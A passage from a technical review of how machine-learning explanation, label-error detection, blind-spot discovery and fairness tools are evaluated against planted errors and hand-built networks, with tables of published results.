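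The tests used two simple rules, such as "A or B?", and five complex ones. Under one complex rule, the letter determines the label if the large box is present. Otherwise, the small box does. A method succeeded on a combination if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects.

Most methods passed this threshold on average for the simple rules, but the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation did not. Scores also shifted towards irrelevant objects whenever the image contained them. Only DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input, succeeded on every combination for both simple rules, and only one of its two versions did so. For the complex rules, just one method succeeded on every combination, and only for one rule. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods overall, highlighted nearly every object in the image whatever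 the rule was, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

The results were even worse when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. Because they had checked which objects each network used, they could blame the methods for these failures with more confidence than Clark and colleagues could. They did not check which pixels within those objects the network used, so the test cannot show whether a map highlights the right part of a letter.

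### Building the network by hand

Zhang and colleagues went further and set a network's weights themselves. Its task is to name the most common colour among the patches in an image. The network first has to recognise exact colour values, which it does with ReLUs. For whole numbers, the expression

$$\text{ReLU}(v-i)-\text{ReLU}(v-i-1)$$

is 1 if *v* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for *i* = *N* from the result for *i* = *N* − 1 leaves 1 only when *v* is exactly *N*. The network applies this check to a pixel's red, green and blue values, adds the three results and subtracts 2. After another ReLU, the total is 1 only if all three values match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. Every pixel in the patches is therefore relevant, and they all matter equally. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights, comparable to a small trained one.

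Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline, a common default, but passed when the baseline was the images' actual background colour, a very dark grey (20 out of 255 in each colour channel). LIME, which groups pixels into segments before scoring them, passed with one segmentation program and failed with another. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often got their signs wrong, so it could not reliably distinguish evidence for a colour from evidence against it.

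Zhang and colleagues also used their network to check the kind of test that Binder and colleagues used, which alters pixels and measures how the output changes. They built a second version of the network that responds unpredictably to colours it wasn't designed for, much as a trained network may respond to images unlike those it has seen. One such test adds pixels back in order of importance. Its ranking of methods had a correlation of 0.42 with the correct ranking for the original network and 0.02 for the unpredictable one.

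Lee and colleagues took the same approach with tabular data, pairing each dataset with a small network that isolates one behaviour. In one pair, some inputs cancel the effect of others. In another, a yes/no input changes the weight of a continuous one. A third has inputs for which zero is meaningful, such as heart rate. The table shows each method's mean squared error on the hand-built networks.

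| Method | Cancelling inputs | Interacting inputs | Meaningful zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 |

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose version of SHAP, estimates the same values as Shapley value sampling, so the large gap between the two methods' results for cancelling inputs probably comes from how they approximate those values.

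Even with a hand-built network, the tester has to decide how to share credit between inputs that act together. Lee and colleagues measured each input's contribution by replacing that input with a baseline value, usually zero. The Shapley rule instead splits an interaction's effect among the inputs involved, so its errors in the middle column may partly reflect a different way of sharing credit.

Lee and colleagues also found the software fault by using hand-built networks. In a test where some inputs cannot affect the predicted class, DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. The popular library Captum applied a normalisation step when explaining the final probabilities, but DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended that step for explaining the raw scores from which the probabilities are calculated. When Lee and colleagues explained the raw scores and applied the step, the error fell to zero. With a trained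 model, it would have been much harder to rule out that the model was really using those inputs.

Results from hand-built networks may not carry over to trained ones. When Lee and colleagues trained networks on the same data, the error of integrated gradients for cancelling inputs was 0.060, compared with 0.175 for their hand-built network. They suspect that the hand-built network cancels inputs in single units, which output zero and block the gradient, while a trained network spreads the cancelling over many units.

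For images and text, Lee and colleagues used trained models, which brought back some of the ambiguity. When the backgrounds gave no clue to the class, about 95% of the attribution fell on the relevant shape for a convolutional network, but only about 70% did for a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of an image. The transformer may have used the background more, or the methods may explain it less well.

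For text, a small language model was trained to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appeared. A method that removes one piece of text at a time gave the trigger the full score of 1.00 in a version of the model that responded very reliably, but only 0.08 in a less reliable version.

### Removing parts from the input

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues let the trained model supply the answer key. If *f* is the model's output and *S* is a part of the input *x*, the part's true importance is

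$$g_S=f(x)-f(x\text{ without }S)$$

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues started from FunnyBirds, a set of computer-drawn birds with interchangeable beaks, wings, tails and other parts. The training data include birds with missing parts, so an image with a wing removed still resembles images the model was trained on. They turned the birds into silhouettes, and then into time series by recording the distance from the centre to each point along the outline. For tables, they restricted three inputs to evenly spaced values and measured the effect of lowering one input by one step. The model does not have to be accurate, because the answer key describes what the model does rather than what it should do.

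The table shows how closely each method's scores matched the key, where 1 is a perfect match. A dash means the method was not tested on that kind of data.

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
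| RISE (random masks) | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

The gradient's near-perfect score on tabular data is expected, because the key measures the effect of a very small change in one input, which is almost the definition of a gradient. A key based on setting each input to zero would probably have favoured other methods. The choice of measure mattered just as much on silhouettes. LIME had the lowest score in the table, but it came first, with 0.93, on a measure of how well a method's scores separate relevant from irrelevant pixels. The gradient scored 0.50 on that measure, no better than chance.

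This framework also takes a side on suppressors. Changing *x*₂ changes the model's output, so the key would count it as important.

### Using explanations to learn about the world

Many researchers use these tools to learn about the world rather than about the model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. It found that 42.5% treated the explanations as evidence about real relationships, such as what makes customers leave. The share was 16.1% in leading business journals.

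Wang and colleagues simulated 81 datasets of 5,000 rows each to find out how often such conclusions would be right. They varied the number of inputs, the correlation between them, the number of squared terms and the number of interactions, with three levels of each (3⁴ = 81). For every dataset, they searched through several kinds of model, chose the most accurate and explained it with SHAP and LIME. They then checked whether a tool's score for an input rises and falls with the true outcome when that input changes, and whether the tool ranks the inputs in the same order as when applied directly to the generating function.

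The answer to the second question comes from running the same tool on the true formula, so any mismatch between the two rankings comes mainly from the model. The comparison would miss a flaw that distorts both rankings in the same way.

Both tools did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME, but both did much worse on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's rank correlation with the true order fell to about 0.5, and LIME's directions were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. A researcher with one real dataset would not know whether it was one of the datasets on which the tools do badly.

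More accurate models gave better explanations, but high accuracy did not guarantee a good explanation. Wang and colleagues compared the SHAP rankings of the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were all within three percentage points. In one dataset, the same input ranked first of 20 in one model and eleventh in another. This is another example of Breiman's multiplicity of good models, and correlated inputs made the problem worse.

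These disagreements can be a sign that an explanation is inaccurate. Across the datasets, the more the ten models agreed on the ranking of inputs, the closer SHAP and LIME came to the true ranking, with correlations of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Agreement between the models' predictions was almost useless for judging the ranking, with correlations below 0.1. Agreement on the ranking was a much weaker guide to whether the directions were right (0.33 for SHAP and 0.22 for LIME). Averaging the explanations of all ten models helped SHAP find the right directions but did not eliminate bad cases.

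Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers should use explanations to suggest hypotheses and then test those hypotheses by other means. As an example, they cite a study that used SHAP to find inputs that might affect whether restaurants survive, and then estimated the effects of those inputs with a method designed for causal questions.

### Choosing the right truth

A rejected loan applicant needs an explanation that matches the model, because only inputs that the model uses can change its decision. An engineer looking for a fault needs one too, to learn whether the model relies on a suppressor, in case the sensor that measures it fails. Tools for these purposes should be tested on models that the tester has built or checked, and a low score in XAI-TRIS is not a good reason to reject them.

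A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response needs an explanation that is true to the data. For this purpose, it is an error to credit a suppressor or to leave out an informative gene because the model used a similar one instead. Tests against the generating function are appropriate here, provided that they cover the whole process, including the choice of model.

Some users need both kinds of explanation. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths within five years without giving it people's body mass index. The version of SHAP that accounts for correlation still gave the index some importance, because it was correlated with inputs the model did use. This misdescribes the model's formula, but if the missing input were ethnicity, it could alert an auditor that the model was relying on stand-ins for it. Chen and colleagues note that a simple check of correlations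 could reveal the same thing.

A doctor, too, would learn more from two scores than from one. If sex strongly affects the model's output but is unrelated to the disease, the model may be using it to correct another measurement. An interaction can produce the same pattern, as with *num1* in Hall's formula, so the doctor would still have to look at how the model combines sex with that measurement.

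## Can debugging tools find errors that were planted?

The right answer is less debatable for planted errors than for suppressor variables. If a tester records 500 repaid loans as defaults, those 500 rows are wrong whatever the model does with them. The difficulty is choosing which errors to plant, because a tool can be good at finding one kind and miss nearly all of another.

### How switched labels change the data

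Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that a row with inputs *x* truly has label 1, and suppose the tester switches each label with probability *r*, regardless of the inputs. An observed 1 is then either a true 1 that the tester left alone or a true 0 that the tester switched:

$$P(\text{observed label }1\mid x)=(1-r)\,p(x)+r\,\bigl(1-p(x)\bigr)=r+(1-2r)\,p(x)$$

At *r* = 0.15, the observed default rate is 0.15 + 0.7*p*(*x*). If 10% of one group of borrowers and 50% of another truly default, the observed rates are 22% and 50%, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 28. The covariance between the label and each input also shrinks to 0.7 times its original value. The order of the inputs therefore stays the same, although it takes more rows to see it. This is why Hall and colleagues could switch 15% of the labels in their *num1*–*num9* data and still expect a tool to find the right four inputs.

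If the inputs fully determine the clean label, *p*(*x*) is always 0 or 1, and a perfect model agrees with 85% of the observed labels. A model that agrees with 99% of the observed labels must have fitted at least 14 of every 15 switched labels.

Switching labels at random does fairly mild damage. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) trained 22 kinds of model on 15 tables with planted label errors. Randomly switching 40% of labels only modestly reduced the performance of a robust version of gradient-boosted trees. Switching 7% of labels in a way that depended on the inputs and the class lowered one neural network's AUC by 4.4% on average.

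### Comparing labels with predictions

The simplest detector flags every row whose label differs from the model's prediction. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and two classes, and the model predicts the true class 95% of the time, whether or not the tester has switched the row's label.

| Labels switched | Switched rows found | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,425 of 1,500 | 425 | 77% |
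| 1% | 95 of 100 | 495 | 16% |

The detection rate is 95% and the false alarm rate 5% in both cases, but a much smaller share of the flagged rows are real errors in the second case. The number of flags is also a poor estimate of the number of errors. Someone who relied on it would conclude that 18.5% of the labels are wrong in the first case and 5.9% in the second. A tool that does well in a test with 15% of labels switched may therefore be of little use on a carefully checked dataset.

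The example assumes that the model has not learned the wrong labels, but in practice it usually trains on them. A large network can memorise them all, and then its predictions match the observed labels and the detector flags nothing. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 20.3% of the labels switched at random, their network's predictions disagreed with 22.0% of the labels after two passes through the training data, and with 0.2% after 40 passes. In other versions of the data, with 8% to 58% of the labels wrong, the predictions disagreed with at most 1.9% of the labels by the end of training.

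Stopping training early can cause false alarms. After two passes over a correctly labeled dataset with 100 classes, the network disagreed with 8.8% of the labels.

### How the main detectors work

Confident learning, a method from 2021 that is available in the software package cleanlab, avoids memorisation by using held-out rows. A common version works as follows:

1. Split the data into parts, and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others.
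2. For each class, take the rows that carry its label and average the probability that the models give to that class. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each row, find the classes whose probability exceeds their threshold and pick the most probable one. If it differs from the row's label, count the row as a likely error.
4. Use these counts to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, and flag that many rows, starting with those whose own label has the lowest probability.

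The thresholds adjust for classes that are difficult to predict. Suppose the model gives loans labelled as defaults an average default probability of 60%. The label "repaid" counts as a likely error if the loan's default probability is 65%, but not if it is 55%, although the model rates default as more likely than repayment in both cases.

Other methods record how the model behaves during training, before it has memorised the errors. The area under the margin (AUM) is the average amount by which the score for the given label exceeds the highest score for any other label. A mislabelled picture of a dog has a low AUM because the correctly labelled dogs train the network to score "dog" higher. The method also plants its own errors to set a cut-off for flagging labels. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains that it gives false labels to a set of "threshold samples" and uses the 99th percentile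 of their AUM.

### How many planted errors they miss

Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared these approaches in 17 settings. They let each method flag as many rows as there were wrong labels, and measured the share of wrong labels it missed. With 20% of labels wrong, flagging rows at random would miss 80% of the wrong labels. The table shows some of the results.

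| Data | Labels wrong | Probabilities averaged over training | Loss at the end of training | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, switched to any other class | 20% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, switched to any other class | 50% | 5.7% | 8.5% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-10, each class switched to one other | 20% | 6.1% | 13.3% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 40% | 12.6% | 15.8% | 16.5% |
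| Clothing photographs, real errors | 38% | 28.4% | 32.3% | 38.4% |
| Table of fetal heart recordings, random switches | 20% | 30.6% | 45.4% | 40.7% |
| Table of card payments (fraud), random switches | 20% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 35.9% |
| Table of mushrooms, random switches | 20% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 1.4% |

The most reliable method was a new one that averages the network's probabilities over all of training and then compares the given label with the most probable other label. AUM was almost as reliable in most settings. Holding rows out of training, which confident learning depends on, did not consistently help the other methods.

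The loss at the end of training did much better here than Li and colleagues' experiment suggests, probably because Pickler and colleagues chose the length of training that gave the best accuracy on separate validation data. This gave their networks less opportunity to memorise the errors.

Confident learning did much worse when all the errors in a class went to the same wrong class. If 20% of cats are given one of nine wrong labels at random, only about 2% of cats are labelled "dog", and a model trained on this data gives "dog" a very low probability for a cat. If all the errors go to "dog", 20% of cats are labelled "dog", and the mislabelled cats no longer stand out from correctly labelled pictures that are hard to recognise. Holding out rows does not prevent this, because the remaining rows contain the same pattern.

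Human errors were harder to find than random switches. With the same photographs and the same type of network, the best method missed 5.7% of the errors when half the labels were switched at random, but 12.6% when 40% of the labels were human errors. People tend to confuse things that look alike, so a test with random switches overstates how well a detector finds human errors. Results also varied greatly with the data. When 20% of the labels in each dataset were switched at random, the same method missed almost none of the errors in the mushroom data but nearly a third of those in the heart recordings.

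### Planting errors where people make them

Planting the errors in ambiguous cases makes a test more realistic. In *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data*, Ali, Kang and Seneviratne (2026) fitted a logistic regression to each table, found the rows where it gave the recorded label the lowest probability, and switched those labels. They then trained a small network to weight eight detectors based on properties of the table, such as its size and class balance. On average, the combination did about as well as confident learning alone, though it did better on some datasets and worse on others.

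In their design, when there are only two classes, the rows with the lowest probabilities are those where the label differs from the regression's prediction, so switching the label makes the two match. If the regression gets 10% of a table wrong and the tester switches 5%, every planted error will match the regression's prediction. A detector based on logistic regression will then tend to rate the planted label as more likely to be correct than the original. Ali and colleagues' version of confident learning used logistic regression, so its results at low switching rates may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary mistakes.

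### Finding errors after the model has memorised them

Li and colleagues looked for traces of wrong labels in a network that had already memorised them. For each training example, the gradient of the loss shows how each of the network's weights would have to change to fit the label better. If *q* is the probability that the network gives to the label, the gradient can be written as

$$\nabla\ell=-(1-q)\,\nabla\varphi$$

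where *φ* compares the label's score with those of the other classes. Memorising the label pushes *q* towards 1, so the gradient shrinks to almost nothing. Dividing it by its total size removes the factor 1 − *q* and leaves the pattern, which shows which weights the example would change most. A cat labelled "dog" has a pattern unlike that of a typical dog. The method gives each example the label of the class that its pattern most resembles, apart from its own, and flags the example if the new label fits better than the old one.

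The table compares this method with confident learning on eleven image sets with wrong labels. By the end of training, the networks had memorised nearly all the errors.

| | Gradient patterns | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for separating wrong from right labels | 0.958 | 0.969 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 94% | 85% |
| Number of flags, relative to the number of errors | 74% | 93% |
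| False alarms on clean data with 100 classes | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| Extra models to train | None | 4 |

Confident learning gives a better estimate of how many labels are wrong, while the gradient method wastes less of a checker's time and works on a model that someone else has trained. When Li and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the average accuracy was almost the same for both methods (90.2% and 90.3%).

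In a dataset with 100 classes, the gradient method also found 54% of the human errors that confused unrelated classes, but only 28% of those that confused related classes. It was much weaker on text, with an average AUC of 0.723, although other methods that used only the final model did worse.

### Noise added to predictions

A tester can also leave the labels alone and add random error to some of the model's predictions. Suppose the model's errors have variance *σ*² and the tester doubles the variance in 5% of the rows. The root-mean-square error over the whole table becomes

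$$\sqrt{0.95\,\sigma^2+0.05\cdot 2\sigma^2}=\sqrt{1.05}\,\sigma\approx 1.025\,\sigma$$

A rise of 2.5% would be easy to overlook, so the test is whether a tool can find the affected rows. The usual tool is residual analysis, which examines residuals, the differences between predictions and true outcomes. Hall and Burt (2019) recommend plotting them to reveal outliers and faulty data in *Why you should care about debugging machine learning models*.

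Affected rows are hard to identify from their individual residuals. In a table of 10,000 rows with normally distributed errors, 79 of the 500 affected rows will have a residual larger than 2*σ*, but so will about 432 of the others. Even the best possible ranking of the rows by their residuals has an AUC of only 0.61. If the tester chose the affected rows at random, failing to find most of them is not a fault in the tool.

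Planted errors are much easier to find if the affected rows share a feature, such as a region. The average squared residual of 500 rows has a standard error of about 6%, so a doubling is obvious to anyone who checks that region. With 20 rows the standard error is 32%, and a tool that searches 1,000 unaffected groups of that size will find about five whose average has doubled by chance. The tester therefore has to report how large the affected group was and how many groups the tool searched.

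Hall and Burt also suggest comparing a complex model with a simpler one that the user trusts. This can detect injected noise better than residuals do. If the two models normally make similar predictions, the affected rows are those where they suddenly differ, and the natural randomness of the outcomes doesn't hide them. Unlike residual analysis, the comparison can also be done before the outcomes are known.

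### Heatmaps as debugging tools

Many developers use explanation tools for debugging, although most don't list suspicious rows. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare these tools to medical instruments. An X-ray can reveal a broken bone and a heart monitor can detect an irregular rhythm, but neither measures overall health. By the same reasoning, developers should test each explanation tool on narrow, well-defined faults.

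Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, did this with four faults and more than a dozen attribution methods.

The first fault was a misleading background. The researchers pasted every bird in the training data onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, then trained a network to tell birds from dogs. It classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the matching animal, so it had clearly learned to use the background. They then used SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, to compare each method's heatmaps with two answer keys. The first key gave equal weight to the whole background, and most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, although two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.1. The second key weighted the background by the method's own heatmap for the background alone, and the scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98. These higher scores are weaker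 evidence than they look, because the second key was based partly on the output of the method being tested.

For the second fault, Adebayo and colleagues switched 10% of the training labels. They compared each mislabelled image's heatmap with one for the same image from a network trained on its correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the heatmaps did little to reveal the fault. This is not very surprising, because a dog in the image is likely to matter whether the label is "dog" or "bird". In a network with only two classes, evidence for one is also evidence against the other, so a heatmap that doesn't distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it can look the same for both labels.

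An appendix reports more promising results for influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a prediction. In Adebayo and colleagues' trial, a user would have had to check an average of 11% of the training set when examples were ranked by their influence on themselves, compared with at least half in a random order. The trial covered only 50 examples, and they call for much more testing. An earlier test by Koh and Liang (2017), described in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021), also switched 10% of the labels and found that influence functions could help uncover them.

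The third fault simulated an accidental reset of a network's weights. This test repeated the 2018 randomization tests, and the explanations from Guided Backpropagation and several related methods again did not change when the top layers changed.

In the fourth case, a network received images of a kind it had not been trained on. For a picture of clothing, the gradient maps from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits looked similar, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.70. However, the rank correlation between the pixels' scores was very close to zero. A developer looking at the maps would probably miss the fault, but a computer would detect it by comparing the scores.

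### What people do with the heatmaps

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help people notice faults in a network. They asked 54 people, most with some experience of machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling software that identifies dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, the network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated how likely they were to recommend the network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

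| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Misleading backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Switched training labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants firmly rejected the network trained on switched labels, but mostly because it named the wrong breeds. The heatmaps influenced them more when they judged the network that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that its heatmaps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but their ratings varied widely and some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that dog breeds are familiar, and that people may rely more on heatmaps when they cannot judge the predictions themselves.

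### Faults that the user does not suspect

In these experiments, the heatmaps came from images that contained the misleading signal. A developer who does not suspect a signal may never look at such an image. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as the signal to the training images of one class only.

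To check what each network had learned, they first added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of these images moved to the planted class, the network counted as relying on the signal. If fewer than 10% moved for every signal and class, it counted as normal.

When a network relies on the tag, the correct heatmap for a tagged image highlights only the tag. The table shows how similar the actual heatmaps were to that heatmap, measured by SSIM, for networks that relied on the tag and for normal networks.

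| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Networks that use the tag score well, but networks that ignore it score nearly as high. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the tag better when the network ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore only weak evidence of a fault. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it.

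Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on X-rays without a tag, the only kind an unsuspecting developer would see. The Guided Backpropagation maps had an SSIM of 0.75, which makes them too similar to give much warning. The maps from the other three methods differed more, with SSIMs between 0.35 and 0.39. But maps from two normal networks would differ too, and a developer with only one network has nothing to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown signals.

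A second user study had 200 participants, some of whom were warned about possible misleading signals. A control group saw only predictions. The others also saw SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training images or results from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as the tag. The control group's median rating of the faulty network was 4, with or without a warning. Without a warning, the median was 3 for each of the three tools, so the tools made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. With a warning, the median fell to 2 only for TCAV. Because the user must think to test for the tag, TCAV is better for checking a suspected problem than for discovering a new one.

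### Planted blind spots

Some tools search for faults without the user having to suspect one first. They look for blind spots, groups of images that share a describable feature and on which a model does much worse than usual. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces SpotCheck, a test for these tools.

SpotCheck generates simple images of squares, circles, text and other objects that vary in size, colour and texture. A network learns to tell whether an image contains a square. To plant a blind spot, the tester chooses a combination of features, such as a square with a blue circle, and gives every matching training image the wrong label. In the formula for switched labels, *r* is 1 inside the blind spot and 0 outside it. The network learns this rule as if it were part of the task, so its accuracy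 is about 99% on other images and close to zero in the blind spot.

A detector that compares labels with predictions would find no errors here, even on held-out rows, because the network predicts the same wrong labels. The tools in SpotCheck can succeed only because they use a separate test set with correct labels.

Plumb and colleagues generated 100 combinations of datasets and networks, each with one to three blind spots. Each tool could return up to ten groups of images. A group counted as correct if at least 80% of its images came from a single blind spot, and a blind spot counted as found if the correct groups together contained at least 80% of its images. The researchers then planted blind spots in photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, and lowered both thresholds to 50%.

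| Tool | Blind spots found, SpotCheck | Groups that were wrong, SpotCheck | Blind spots found, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own tool, reduces the network's internal description of each image to two numbers and looks for clusters of images with low confidence. The share of wrong groups leaves out cases where a tool found no blind spot, so it may be too favourable to the weaker tools. All four tools found a smaller share of the blind spots when there were more of them, partly because they tended to merge several into one group. Most earlier tests had planted only one blind spot, which made the task easier.

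Every tool did much worse on photographs than on coloured shapes, despite the lower thresholds. Spotlight did better than Domino on the shapes, but Domino did better on photographs. Domino's advantage came partly from CLIP, a network trained on a huge number of photographs, which probably helps more with real scenes than with shapes. Choosing a tool by its SpotCheck score is therefore risky, although the effect of having more blind spots appeared in both kinds of data.

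The photographs also made the answer key less certain. In 25 of 90 cases, the network did not learn all of the planted blind spots, and Plumb and colleagues excluded those cases. A network trained on photographs probably has natural blind spots too, so a group that doesn't match a planted blind spot may still be a real discovery, and they therefore did not report a share of wrong groups for COCO. They also left open whether blind spots created by wrong labels resemble those that arise naturally, for example when a type of image is rare in the training data. A natural blind spot rarely makes a network wrong about nearly every image in it, so it would probably be harder to find.

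## Can fairness tools find bias that was planted?

The tools tested in SpotCheck had to discover for themselves which images a network got wrong. A fairness tool usually has an easier search because the user names the groups to compare, such as men and women. The tool then calculates a few rates from the model's decisions and the labels. The calculations are rarely wrong, but the rates can differ by chance, the labels can be biased, and a remedy can improve the rates without making the decisions fairer.

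### The measures

Suppose an employer uses a model to select job applicants, and an auditor compares protected group B with group A. The true positive rate is the share of qualified applicants the model selects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants it selects.

| Measure | What it compares | Uses labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | B's selection rate divided by A's | No |
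| Demographic parity | Selection rates, which should be equal | No |
| False positive rate gap | False positive rates | Yes |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rates, which should be equal | Yes |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates, which should both be equal | Yes |
| Predictive parity | The share of selected people who are qualified, which should be equal | Yes |

American employment regulators apply the four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb rather than a law, to the adverse impact ratio. *A Responsible Machine Learning Workflow with Focus on Interpretable Models* (Gill, Hall and colleagues, 2020) explains that a ratio below 0.80 that is also statistically significant counts as initial evidence of discrimination, which the employer must rebut.

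### Two identical groups

The simplest test contains no bias. Suppose groups A and B each have 50 applicants, and the model selects every applicant with a probability of 30%. B's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of A's in about 23% of samples, and A's will fall below four-fifths of B's in another 23%. A tool that always compares the lower rate with the higher one will therefore falsely report bias in about 46% of samples. With 200 applicants in each group, the chance that B's rate falls below four-fifths of A's is about 7%, and with 1,000 it is less than 0.1%.

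Requiring statistical significance at the usual 5% level cuts the false alarm rate for group B to about 2.5%, but it also makes real bias harder to detect in small samples. If the tester plants a ratio of 0.70 by selecting 30% of group A and 21% of group B, the full rule flags group B in roughly 18% of samples with 50 applicants per group, and in 96% of samples with 1,000 per group.

### Labels switched in one group

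Earlier tests switched labels in both directions, but bias usually works in one direction. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, half of them truly qualified, and the tester relabels 100 qualified members of B as unqualified. Now 500 people in A and 400 in B are labeled qualified, a B-to-A ratio of 0.80.

The table compares two models. One selects exactly the people who are truly qualified. The other reproduces the switched labels, which it could learn to do if, for example, the 100 relabelled people all lived in the same district.

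| | Follows true merit | Copies the switched labels |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy on the switched labels | 95% | 100% |
| False positive rate on the switched labels | A 0%, B 16.7% | A 0%, B 0% |
| True positive rate on the switched labels | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 100% |
| True positive rate on the true labels | A 100%, B 100% | A 100%, B 80% |

The first model selects 100 of the 600 people in B labelled "unqualified", which gives the false positive rate of 16.7%. An auditor who has only the switched labels would conclude that this model is less accurate and favours unqualified members of B. The second model, which rejects a fifth of the qualified people in B, satisfies equalized odds perfectly. It also passes the four-fifths rule, because its ratio is exactly 0.80 and the rule flags only ratios below that. A measure can therefore be calculated correctly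 and still mislead, and the tester can notice this only by keeping a copy of the original labels and scoring the model against those too.

Two biases can also hide each other. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives an example, applied here to a group of 800 people, 200 of whom are qualified. The tester deletes two-thirds of the 600 unqualified people, leaving 200, and relabels half of the qualified people as unqualified. Of the 400 people now in the data, 100 are labelled "qualified", which is 25%, the same as before. If a quarter of the other group is also qualified, a tool that compares label rates will find no disparity, even though half of the qualified people in the first group have the wrong label.

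### Can a fairness constraint undo the damage?

Some fairness software also retrains the model under a constraint such as equalized odds. Blum and Stangl proved that this can make the model more accurate when the training data are biased, although people often assume it makes the model less accurate.

In their set-up, the best possible classifier selects the same share of both groups, and a random fraction *η* of the labels disagree with its decisions. The tester then deletes each positive example in group B with probability 1 − *β*. Suppose *η* and *β* are both 1/3, and the best classifier would select 900 members of B, 600 with positive labels and 300 with negative ones. About 200 of the positive examples survive the deletions, so the negative examples outnumber them, and a model trained only for accuracy will reject all 900.

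Equalized odds can prevent this. A model that rejects everyone in B has a true positive rate of zero there, so it must also reject everyone in A, where the labels are sound and the mistakes are costly. The constraint still permits the best classifier, because random deletions leave its true and false positive rates unchanged. With unlimited data, training under the constraint recovers the best classifier if

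$$(1-r)(1-2\eta)+r\bigl[(1-\eta)\beta-\eta\bigr]>0$$

where *r* is the share of the population in group B. The first term is the accuracy that the model would lose in A by rejecting everyone, and the second is the accuracy that it would lose in B, or gain if the term is negative.

The result for equalized odds does not extend to switched labels. In the example with 100 relabelled people, the model that follows true merit has unequal false positive rates, so equalized odds rules it out. Equal opportunity still permits it, because the true positive rates are equal. Blum and Stangl proved that equal opportunity can recover the best classifier despite deletions, random one-sided switching or both, if A is large enough and the labels are not too noisy. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extended the result to other kinds of data, provided the most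 accurate classifier is fair and robust.

### Testing the theorem with limited data

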